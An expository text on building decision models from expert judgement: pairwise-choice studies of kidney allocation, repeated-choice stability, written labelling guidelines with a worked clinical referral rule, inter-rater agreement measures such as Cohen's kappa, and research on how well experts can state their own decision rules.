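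Freedman and colleagues report e^u instead of u, with 1 for the top patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks. The same patient scored 0.24 with skin cancer and 0.10 with heavy drinking instead. The 70-year-old who had skin cancer and drank heavily scored 0.003. A score of 0.24 means that about 81 per cent of people would pick the top patient over the one with skin cancer. The researchers stress that it doesn't mean saving the top patient is four times as important. A small advantage that everybody notices can therefore produce a bigger gap in scores than a large one that people disagree about.

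The size of the gaps between the weights mattered very little when the weights were used to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange found a kidney for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the new weights, but with them it matched the highest-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked kind. The results were almost the same when the new weights were replaced with evenly spaced ones between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same order.

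The researchers also fitted a linear utility with one weight each for age, drinking and cancer. Their published table seems to reverse the order of the heavy drinker and the patient with cancer, probably because some numbers were printed in the wrong rows. In a linear model, the score for two drawbacks must be the product of the scores for each one alone, and the printed numbers satisfy this only if some of them are moved to other rows. With that correction, both fits rank the eight patients in the same order, though the fits still differ slightly. Multiplying the separate scores for drinking and cancer gives 0.024, but the young patient with both scored 0.036, so the second drawback lowered the score less than a linear model implies.

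Pooling everyone's choices into a single set of scores hides disagreement. The algorithm then always puts the healthy light drinker ahead of the healthy heavy drinker, although some participants chose the other way. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same choices to estimate how weights vary across the population, and had the algorithm draw a new set of weights for each patient-donor pair that joined the exchange. The patients it matched ranked higher, on average, by the weights drawn. Part of this improvement was to be expected, because the algorithm maximised scores from the same weights that the test used.

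### The same pair, twenty times

Most such surveys include each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues studied whether people would give the same answer on another day. In the larger of their two studies, people chose between kidney patients who differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients swapped and the features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

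The researchers measured stability as how often a person gave their own most common answer. It was about 99 per cent or higher on three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent on three contested pairs, where people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. Across both studies, the researchers put this rate at 10 to 18 per cent. The lowest possible stability score is 50 per cent, and somebody who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59, so a score of 86 indicates less stability than it seems to. Only five of the 52 participants analysed were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

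Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers when a pair was repeated. On one contested pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The best explanation the researchers found was that the two patients were close when scored with the weights estimated for each person. The smaller the gap, the less stable the person's answers (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). The repeated pairs were also used to estimate the weights, which may make the link look somewhat stronger than it is.

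Close pairs are also the most useful to a model builder. If the expert is certain to choose one patient, the builder learns almost nothing from her choice, while a near tie shows where her trade-offs lie. Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend asking the same hard questions at different times when the stakes are high. If she picks the same patient 17 times out of 20, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of about 1.7 between the two patients' scores. The gap would be the same whether she was torn each time, didn't care, or changed her mind after the third session.

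The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for models of different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, the models for different sessions agreed only 88 per cent of the time.

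### What the choosers said

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. The interviewees discussed which features should count, then chose a patient from each of three pairs and explained why. Two of the pairs were from Boerstler and colleagues' set of contested pairs.

Ten of the 20 used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. For some, having any dependents mattered but having two instead of one didn't. Others counted time on the waiting list only from about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored small differences. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, two people counted child dependents only if the children or the patient were young. A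 linear utility has to give the step from no dependents to one the same value as the step from one to two, and it can't make that value depend on the patient's age.

Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many said that assigning weights came closest to what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not precise numbers.

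All 20 were members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Boerstler and colleagues also recruited there, and Freedman and colleagues used Mechanical Turk. None of the three studies set out to recruit transplant specialists. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or patients might show different amounts of instability, and Freedman and colleagues didn't want a real exchange to use their weights. So these studies are good evidence about problems that can arise with the method, but weak evidence about how often they arise with experts. A transplant surgeon may have firmer views than someone new to the question, and may also have more thresholds.

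### Specialists and risky customers

Huang and Perez, who worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Young, built a model for a large financial institution to score how likely a customer was to be involved in money laundering, based on 24 background features and no transactions. They made up 188 customer profiles and showed them to specialist investigators in sets of four, asking for the riskiest and the least risky in each. If customer A is the riskiest and D the least, the investigator has in effect compared A with the other three and D with B and C, so one answer settles five of the six possible pairs.

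Each profile got 1 point when an investigator picked it as the riskiest of four, −1 when picked as the least risky and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged these points over several questionnaires that grouped the profiles differently, then converted the averages into risk scores. For example, a profile riskier than three quarters of the others has a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of being the riskiest in its group and a less than 2 per cent chance (0.25³) of being the least risky. Its average should be about 0.41, so the researchers could infer its position from that average. The conversion assumes that investigators make no mistakes and that the overall spread of risk is known. Huang and Perez list both assumptions as shortcomings.

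A linear classifier trained on the 188 scores sorted 89 per cent of 52 new profiles correctly into high and low risk. The cut-off came from an industry standard for how many high-risk customers a bank may miss. The same investigators labelled the new profiles by the same method, so the 89 per cent measures how well the model reproduces their judgement, not whether the model or the investigators can identify money launderers.

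They then tested the model on 4,000 real customers whom the institution's alerts had flagged. Investigators reviewed all of them and recommended further action on 28 of the 1,500 that the model rated riskiest and on three of the other 2,500. A random 1,500 of these customers would have included about 12 such cases, so the model more than doubled the number found, which is a good result for a model based on 188 invented profiles. Huang and Perez emphasise a less useful comparison, that the rate of such cases was 15.5 times as high in the riskiest group as in the rest.

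But the profiles may not have been very useful for finding conditions like the AND in the referral rule. Huang and Perez chose them to estimate each feature's effect on its own. Twenty-four features allow 276 interactions between two features, and 188 profiles are too few to estimate them all.

### Models that don't assume a straight line

Cousins and colleagues propose a two-stage model that can handle thresholds and interactions, which are a problem for linear utilities. In the first stage, the model converts each feature's value with a separate rule, which it learns from the person's choices. The rule might ignore the feature, count it only above a threshold, or give less and less credit for each extra unit. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another. In the second stage, the model adds up the converted values and applies a formula such as Bradley–Terry.

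This kind of model can represent the doctor's referral rule by adding two points for breathlessness only when oxygen is low, and one point each for chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Every urgent patient then has at least two points, and every other patient has at most one. The doctor doesn't have to name the interaction between breathlessness and oxygen, because the software can look for it, but the patients she compares must include some who reveal it.

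Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants and on five simulated people who followed rules that the interviewees had described. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
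| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The two-stage model predicted the simulated people's choices better than logistic regression did. For one of them, it also recovered the thresholds the researchers had built in: having any dependents and having waited more than six years. With real people it had almost no advantage. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted far more than the second. That looks like the sort of rule the interviewees described, but the model predicted this participant's choices only slightly better than logistic regression (78 against 76 per cent), and nobody asked the participant whether the description was right. Cousins and colleagues accept that user studies are still needed.

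In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) assume only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some policies that satisfy this assumption, even the best linear model makes errors of the same order as random guessing, and that adding transformations and interactions doesn't always help. Their method can fit any such policy, but it penalizes departures from a linear model by an amount determined from the data. It learns from overall scores given alongside scores for each criterion, so a builder who has only pairwise choices can't use it without modification.

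On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their method removed up to 69 per cent of the error that a better model could eliminate, compared with linear regression. But the ratings were so noisy that predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly. They also applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16 per cent of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had combined the three scores in the same way.

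The proofs concern worst cases, and neither paper shows that experts' policies are usually that far from linear. In these data, assuming a linear policy added little error on average. But a small average error can hide a serious error on a rare combination, as it did with the referral rule.

### What a choice records

People's choices are good evidence of how they trade one thing against another in a particular case. The choices made by Freedman and colleagues' participants show that they held heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer in remission, although they never said how much worse they considered it.

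However, a dataset of choices doesn't record the reasons for them. In one of Keswani and colleagues' pairs, patient A would gain five more years of life, had one more dependent and was of normal weight, while patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees chose A, which would be recorded the same way for each of them, but their reasons differed. One said that A was better on every feature that mattered and that they were "not even gonna look at" the waiting list. Another gave A three points and B two, including one for the longer wait. A third thought the waiting list relevant but considered two years too small a difference to count. If patient B had waited ten years longer, the third person might well have switched, while the first presumably wouldn't have.

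A record of the choices alone would also leave out how sure the experts were. One interviewee picked a patient in another pair and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model builder can capture some of this doubt by repeating questions, recording how long each answer takes, or letting the expert declare a tie, which some versions of the Bradley–Terry model can handle. Thresholds are harder to detect. If an expert ignores waiting times under five years, the builder needs pairs on both sides of the five-year mark to notice this, but has little reason to include them unless somebody has mentioned the threshold.

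## Written labelling guidelines

An expert who ignores waiting times under five years can write that down in a labelling guideline, so the builder doesn't have to discover it from pairs of cases. Some guidelines fill half a page, while the people who rate Google's search results work from more than 170 pages, according to *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024).

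### The parts of a guideline

Besides label definitions and conditions, a guideline often needs thresholds, and exceptions for cases where a condition would give the wrong label. If two clauses can point to different labels, it needs to state which takes precedence. It also needs a label for cases with missing information and some worked examples close to the boundaries between labels.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a guideline for labelling the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Each label has a definition and six worked examples. A factual statement about a bad event counts as neutral, and a tweet is negative only if it explicitly passes judgement. Labellers mark unintelligible tweets as "indeterminate". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling labellers what to ignore, for example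 writing style when they are checking facts.

The doctor's referral rule might look like this as a guideline entry. The numbers are as invented as the rule.

*Referrals, version 1. "Urgent" means that a doctor sees the patient today, and "not urgent" means an appointment within two weeks. "Can't tell" means that somebody has to get more information first. Apply clauses 3 and 4 before the others.*

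1. *Urgent if the patient has low oxygen (a saturation under 92 per cent) and breathlessness.*
2. *Urgent if the patient has chest pain and an abnormal ECG.*
3. *If the patient has chronic lung disease, count her oxygen as low only when it is at least 3 points below her usual level.*
4. *Ignore an ECG abnormality that was already there a year ago.*
5. *If neither clause 1 nor clause 2 applies, but a missing finding could make one of them apply, choose "can't tell" and name the finding.*
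6. *Otherwise, not urgent.*

*Example: a patient with a saturation of 90 per cent and chest pain, but a normal ECG and comfortable breathing, is not urgent (clause 6).*

A labeller who records the clause along with the label would handle three new patients as follows.

| Patient | Label | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation 90, breathless in bed, chest pain, no ECG yet | Urgent | 1 |
| Chronic lung disease, saturation 88 (usually 89), breathless in bed, no chest pain, normal ECG | Not urgent | 3, then 6 |
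| Saturation 97, breathing comfortably, chest pain, no ECG yet | Can't tell (ECG) | 5 |

The patient with a saturation of 90 shows why the order matters. Her ECG is missing, so without the opening words of clause 5, a labeller could defend either "urgent" or "can't tell". If each of the four findings can be present, absent or unknown, there are 81 possible descriptions. Leaving the exceptions aside, 17 are urgent, 25 are not urgent, and 39 fall under clause 5, without which labellers would have to guess.

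For the patient with lung disease, the label "not urgent" on its own would also fit a doctor who doesn't care about breathlessness, but the clause number rules that out. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, go further and have labellers record only the clause, then convert it to a label using a table that the labellers never see. The researchers argue that someone who had to give both could choose a label first and then look for a clause to fit it.

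### Drafting and measuring agreement

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual drafting cycle. Experts write a first version with short definitions and an "I don't know" label, so that nobody has to force an ambiguous text into a category. At least two experts then label the same 40 or 50 texts without seeing each other's answers. They measure their agreement, discuss the disagreements, revise the guideline and label again. In the researchers' experience, two rounds are usually enough. Other people can then label the remaining texts.

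Boudoua and colleagues say those 40 or 50 texts should be a representative sample. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) instead recommend a first batch full of difficult cases in *Thomson*, a report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work. A representative sample gives a fair estimate of agreement, but a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of missing a combination of findings that occurs in one referral in 50. A batch of difficult cases reveals more faults in the guideline's wording, but its agreement figure will make the guideline seem worse than it is.

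The percentage of cases on which two people agree is a poor measure, because they would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept her own proportions of labels. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

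Suppose two doctors, Adams and Baker, label 50 referrals with version 1 of the guideline, and no findings are missing.

| | Baker: urgent | Baker: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Adams: urgent | 8 | 6 |
| Adams: not urgent | 4 | 32 |

Adams and Baker agree on 40 of the 50 patients, so pₒ is 0.80. Adams calls 28 per cent of the 50 patients urgent and Baker 24 per cent. By chance, both would choose "urgent" for 0.28 × 0.24 = 0.067 of the patients and "not urgent" for 0.72 × 0.76 = 0.547, so pₑ is 0.614. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.48.

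Boudoua and colleagues call 0.6 acceptable but also give 0.8 as the usual minimum, so there isn't a firm standard. Adams and Baker fall short of both figures.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each doctor called half the patients urgent, the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If each called only six patients urgent and they agreed on just one of them, kappa would be 0.05. The low figure seems fair for triage, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this dependence as a limitation of kappa. Two doctors who together call 11 patients urgent but agree on only one don't share a policy, no matter how many other patients they both call non-urgent.

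Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. For ordered labels, such as five levels of urgency, weighted kappa counts a disagreement of one level as less serious than a disagreement of four.

### What a dispute reveals

Adams and Baker disagree about ten patients. The six whom only Adams calls urgent all have low oxygen and get breathless on the stairs but not at rest. Version 1 doesn't define breathlessness. When the doctors discuss it, Adams agrees that breathlessness on the stairs shouldn't count, and they add "at rest" to clause 1. Once she changes those six labels, kappa rises to 0.75.

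The four patients whom only Baker calls urgent all have chronic lung disease and are breathless at rest, with a saturation 2 points below their usual level. Baker understands clause 3 but thinks its 3-point threshold is too strict, because such patients can get much worse overnight. Adams thinks a lower threshold would fill the clinic with people who are always like this. Better wording won't resolve the disagreement, because the doctors want different things from the rule and somebody has to choose between those aims.

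One way to tell these situations apart is to ask each doctor to label the disputed case using the other's reading of the clause. If they then give the same label and neither objects, the wording was the problem. If Baker can apply Adams's reading but still thinks the patient should be seen today, the doctors disagree about the case itself.

Researchers don't always check so directly. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot cases to clear up ambiguous rules and treated any later disagreement among its five labellers as genuine. The paper argues that unclear rules would have produced more random answers, whereas all five labellers gave different labels for only about 1 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence, because an unclear word like "breathlessness" splits labellers into two camps and so would hardly ever produce five different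 labels.

Sometimes the task itself makes it hard for experts to agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts checked health claims from Reddit against research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low in the second round despite clearer label definitions, although that round covered only five claims. For the third round, the researchers dropped claims that no randomised trial could verify and told the experts which patients, treatment and outcome to look for.

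Other disagreements don't appear in the labels. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, two people labelled 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective by choosing from 12 clauses. They chose different clauses for 115 sentences, but 66 of these still got the same label from both people. A builder who had collected only labels would have counted all 66 as agreement. Such differences can be harmless. For example, a patient with all four findings is urgent under both clause 1 and clause 2. But if the experts later revise one clause, labellers who relied on different clauses may start to give different labels.

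If experts still disagree after discussion, someone has to decide. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. She saw both answers and the evidence for them, and could reject both. If only one expert had answered, she still checked the answer. Chen and colleagues likewise name a neutral expert in advance to settle deadlocks, and they advise against a majority vote.

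An expert's ruling on one patient helps with the next only if it becomes part of the guideline. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a language model rewrites the guideline after an expert has answered questions about an ambiguous label. The researchers instruct the model to add only rules that the expert stated or clearly implied, and to leave everything else unsettled. This is sensible because a language model could easily fill the gap with a plausible rule that no expert had approved.

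### One view or many

Whether Baker's dissent is a problem depends on the purpose of the labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which all labellers apply one written view, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own.

Prescriptive labelling suits anyone who needs a model to behave in one specified way, such as a social media company that has to enforce its content policy. Disagreement between labellers then means a labeller has made a mistake or the guideline is inadequate, and either problem needs fixing. Another advantage is that outsiders can read the view the guideline prescribes and object to it.

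Descriptive labelling suits researchers who want to know how people's views differ. Before writing any rules, for example, a hospital association may want to find out whether doctors at different hospitals disagree about what is urgent. Kappa can't measure the quality of such labels, because a low value may reflect honest differences, carelessness or both. The labellers also have to represent the people whose views matter, which can take dozens or hundreds of labellers per case. Averaging their answers into one label would hide the differences the researchers want to study.

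Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of its members agreed on 74 per cent of posts on average, but chance alone would produce about 67 per cent, so Fleiss' kappa was only 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed on 94 per cent of posts, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

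A short definition therefore didn't improve agreement, but the detail in the full guidelines did. This is good evidence that people can apply a long set of written rules consistently, at least to short posts. It doesn't show that the rules were right, since 20 people can apply a bad definition just as consistently.

Röttger and colleagues want dataset creators to choose one approach and say which they chose, because a dataset that mixes the two can't be used to survey opinions or to teach a model one policy. Many datasets mix them. A clinic could still use both approaches in turn, first collecting its doctors' own labels to see where they differ and then writing a guideline for a second set of labels, as long as it keeps the two sets apart.

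### Flaws in published guidelines

*Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examines the instructions that researchers give to people who rate computer-generated text. Of 677 papers with human evaluation from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022, only 202 published their guidelines. These papers contained 227 guidelines, 77 per cent of which had at least one flaw.

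The researchers sorted the flaws into seven types and a catch-all category that mostly covers incomplete text. The table shows how each type might occur in a referral guideline.

| Type of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical issues | Labellers see patients' names, with no mention of consent |
| Unconscious bias | The form describes "not urgent" as the usual answer |
| Ambiguous definition | Labellers can't tell whether to judge how ill a patient is now or how ill she may become |
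| Unclear rating | The form has five levels of urgency but describes only the highest and the lowest |
| Edge cases | No clause covers a patient without an ECG |
| Prior knowledge | Labellers have to interpret ECGs, but nobody has trained them |
| Inflexible instructions | Labellers have to rate every sentence of the referral letter separately |

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common.

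The guidelines averaged about 250 words, so the 77 per cent figure mostly describes brief instructions and is weak evidence about long documents that experts have revised several times. Four college students identified the flaws. Two read each guideline and a third settled disagreements, with a respectable average kappa of 0.72. But the study didn't test whether flawed guidelines led to worse labels, and a missing consent statement probably wouldn't. We also can't tell whether the guidelines that were kept private were better.

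Guidelines written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, had fewer flaws by the same standard, though more than half still had at least one. Ruan and colleagues therefore suggest letting a language model write the first draft. Chen and colleagues do this, then have a person revise the draft using the list of flaws and a model check it again before any expert uses it. They write that this closes most of the gaps in a guideline, but they give no measurements. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, the best automatic check scored only 0.54 out of 1 on the published guidelines (an average F1 score, which counts both missed flaws and false alarms). Today's models would probably do better.

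In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians mark medical terms in patients' notes and match them to a standard vocabulary. When software had already filled in some of the answers, the clinicians corrected wrong labels but let through some terms that shouldn't have been marked at all, and they added fewer terms of their own. Afterwards they thought they had been thorough. An expert who edits a machine's draft guideline may similarly correct the clauses in front of her without noticing that one is missing.

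### Costs and replies

Guidelines take a lot of expert time. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) describes a guideline for marking the outcomes of clinical trials in research abstracts. Its creators worked through 132 of their 500 abstracts, in three batches, before considering version 1 finished. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, choosing guideline clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for choosing labels, although only two people used each method.

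Thresholds can also suggest more precision than the experts have. A patient with a saturation of 91 is hardly different from one with 92, but under clause 1 the difference can determine whether a patient sees a doctor today. Experts who dislike giving numbers as weights or probabilities also have to give them for thresholds. A note could at least record whether the 92 comes from a study, a convention or a guess.

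No guideline covers every case. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of rules, and they point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Suppose an ambulance brings in a breathless patient on an oxygen mask, with a saturation of 96. Under version 1 she isn't urgent, though any doctor would see her at once. The author can add a clause that counts every patient on oxygen as having low oxygen, but then people who have used oxygen at home for years become urgent every time they are breathless. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) warns of such side effects and notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of a guideline. Rerunning the old cases after every change, as MYCIN's builders did, would help.

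Guidelines can also hide real disagreement. If the clinic's director sides with Adams and tells Baker to apply clause 3 as it stands, kappa for their 50 patients rises from 0.75 to 1. Baker hasn't changed her mind, but the new training labels no longer show that an experienced doctor would have seen four of these patients the same day.

One practical reply from defenders of guidelines is to number the versions and store the text with the labels, as Boudoua and colleagues recommend, so that a later user can tell which rule a label follows. *EvidenceOutcomes* made three changes after labelling was finished and called the result version 2. One change concerned the word "or" in phrases like "grade 3 or worse", where it acts as a mathematical symbol rather than separating two outcomes. Recording the clause behind each label also makes it easier to find the labels that a revision affects, though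 not all of them, because a loosened clause also covers patients it didn't apply to before.

A dissent note records the disagreement that the guideline leaves out. A one-line note next to clause 3 might read, "Baker would use 2 points, because these patients can get worse overnight." If a patient with lung disease later comes to harm, the clinic will know which threshold to reconsider. The note doesn't affect the model unless the builder uses it, for example by training on both doctors' labels for those patients.

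For cases that nobody foresaw, the guideline can include an escalation label, meaning that a senior doctor should decide. This differs from "can't tell" because the facts may be complete and only the rule is missing, as with the patient with the oxygen mask. The guideline's author can use such cases to find where the text needs work, and a model can learn to pass similar ones on. But labellers who are tired or unsure may use the label too often. In the myeloma project, the researchers left out of the test every question that both experts had declined to answer. That makes sense if there is no answer to score against, but it probably also removes some of the hardest questions.

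### The argument for guidelines

The case for building a decision model from written guidelines rests on four premises:

1. Experts can state the reasons for their decisions.
2. Labellers or graders apply those reasons as the experts meant them.
3. The model learns those reasons and not a stand-in, meaning some other feature that happens to go with them in the training cases.
4. An examiner can test the reasons one by one.

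If all four hold, an examiner can check whether the model makes the same decisions as the experts, and for the same reasons. She could then learn something about how the model would handle patients unlike any in the training data, which she might not learn from a high score on familiar cases.

Feigenbaum and Michie already doubted the first premise, that experts can accurately describe how they decide, when experts were dictating rules to engineers. The premise doesn't have to hold completely, because a guideline that covers most of what a doctor does is still useful if the clinic knows which patients it leaves out. But a doctor who is wrong about her own reasons can't identify those patients.

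The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Röttger and colleagues' labellers applied detailed rules consistently, but Ruggeri and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about which clause applied. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.46 and 0.58 for labels in two batches, but only 0.29 and 0.39 for clauses. Some drop is natural with 12 options instead of two. Labellers may also stop consulting the guidelines. The two who chose labels directly said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on, and looked at the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. In the Setswana project, agreement fell in later batches, and two of the labellers began to give the same label many times in a row. Graders can also misread a clause, although they don't get tired.

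A model can also assign the right label but match it to the wrong guideline clause, which is a reason for caution about the third premise. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model to match social media posts to descriptions of different kinds of sexism. It correctly flagged 788 sexist posts in the test set but chose the wrong description for 423 of them.

The fourth premise holds only if the examiner can change one condition and leave the rest alone. This is easy with four findings on a form. In a referral letter, a patient's breathlessness may also come up in her medication and the reason for the visit, so the examiner would have to rewrite all three passages consistently.

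A builder who collects pairwise choices does not need the first two premises, because nobody has to state or interpret a reason. But the examiner then has no list of reasons to test.

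## How far experts can state the rules they follow

The case for guidelines assumes that experts can state the reasons for their decisions. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1960s, usually by asking experts how much weight they give each fact and comparing their answers with their actual decisions.

In these studies, an expert judges many cases described by the same kinds of facts. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce her judgements, and these are the inferred rule. She also states her rule by dividing 100 points among the kinds of facts to show how much she thinks each one counts. The researchers rescale the inferred weights to add up to 100 and compare them with her stated weights.

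Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). Two or three facts typically accounted for most of what a regression could predict about the experts' judgments, but the experts believed they used more. They overstated the importance of minor facts and understated the importance of the ones that drove their decisions. If this is right, a model built from the weights experts state will rely on facts that the experts mostly ignore.

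### A mismatch without a mistake

The referral doctor shows why this comparison can mislead. Suppose she judges all 16 possible patients and follows her rule every time. Five of the eight patients with low oxygen are urgent, compared with two of the eight without it, so the regression gives low oxygen a weight of 5/8 − 2/8 = 0.375. The other three findings get the same weight. Rescaled to total 100, the weights are 25 each, but she said 30, 20, 20 and 30. She seems to overrate oxygen and the ECG, even though she knows her rule perfectly, because the comparison uses weights and neither set can express her rule.

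The referral doctor would also seem inconsistent. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat R², the share of the variation in someone's judgements that the regression reproduces, as a measure of how consistently that person uses the facts, and 1 − R² as a measure of inconsistency. The doctor's R² is 0.57, so an analyst would attribute 43 per cent of the variation in her judgements to inconsistency when there is none.

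Doherty and colleagues say hundreds of studies have found regression models of expert judgment useful, even where the expert's mental steps are different. They don't claim that a regression copies an expert's thinking. One use is to show people the weights inferred from their own judgments, which helps them learn a complex task much better than hearing whether each answer was right.

Researchers can look for conditions like the doctor's AND if they plan for it. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 facts in Standard & Poor's reports. Slovic used analysis of variance to test whether the effect of one fact changed with the level of another. It did so substantially for both brokers, and a form that asks for 11 weights could not record such effects.

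Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that self-insight studies recover two models, one from the expert's decisions and one from her description of them, and that either recovery can go wrong. When people could describe their own triage judgements more freely, many said that what they looked at next depended on what they had already found, or that some facts couldn't make up for others. A questionnaire that makes such a person assign a weight to every fact forces her to misdescribe how she decides, and the researchers may then conclude that she lacks insight.

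### When the facts go together

Regression also estimates weights less precisely when facts usually occur together. Suppose patients' oxygen saturation and breathing rate tend to get worse together, with a correlation of 0.9. One doctor goes only by the saturation, while another gives both equal weight. Their scores for the same patients have a correlation of 0.97, so a few slips can make one doctor's record look like the other's. The uncertainty about each weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with unrelated facts, and an analyst would need more than five times as many cases to make up for that.

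This can produce the pattern that Slovic and Lichtenstein described. If the regression gives most of the shared weight to saturation, the doctor will seem to rely on that fact and to overestimate how much she uses the other. This matters less if the model is only meant to predict her decisions, because either set of weights will predict them well as long as new patients resemble the old ones.

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing cases in which the facts vary independently, and the objection doesn't apply to studies that did this. But the doctor then has to judge patients she would hardly ever meet, such as one with very low oxygen who is breathing normally, and she may handle them differently from real patients.

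### Recognising one's own policy

An expert who can't produce accurate weights may still recognise them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested recognition and found more self-insight than stated weights had suggested.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had computed from their decisions. If the doctors had clearly understood a policy that the statistics missed, they should have found their own account easier to identify. In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors selected while deciding what to prescribe. Such a record needs neither a regression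 nor a self-report, and it can at least rule out information a doctor never looked at, since she can't have used it.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a review of research on how well people know their own minds, questions the idea that much of our decision-making is unconscious, and attributes many of the claims to poor tests of awareness. That seems a fair criticism of the studies that compare weights. They are good evidence that experts can't reliably give numbers that match a regression, but weaker evidence about whether experts can state a condition such as "low oxygen matters if the patient is breathless", because experts in most of them were never asked for one.

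### Dictated rules and derived rules

*Problems of decision rule elicitation in a classification task* (Mechitov, Moshkovich and Olson, 1994) compares two ways to learn how a person sorts cases into classes. The person can state if–then rules, or classify cases while the analyst infers the rules from the answers.

Dictated rules have to be complete and free of contradictions, as Olson and colleagues (1995) say in *The Role of Rules and Examples in the Process of Knowledge Acquisition*. That is harder than it sounds. Suppose the referral doctor dictates two rules in a hurry:

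- a patient with low oxygen and breathlessness is urgent
- a patient with a normal ECG is not urgent

Each rule is a sensible rough description of her practice. But two of the 16 possible patients now get both labels, because they have low oxygen, breathlessness and a normal ECG. Another six get no label, including the patient with only chest pain and an abnormal ECG. A program can find both kinds of fault without any medical knowledge, but it can't tell whether a complete and consistent set of rules is the one she follows.

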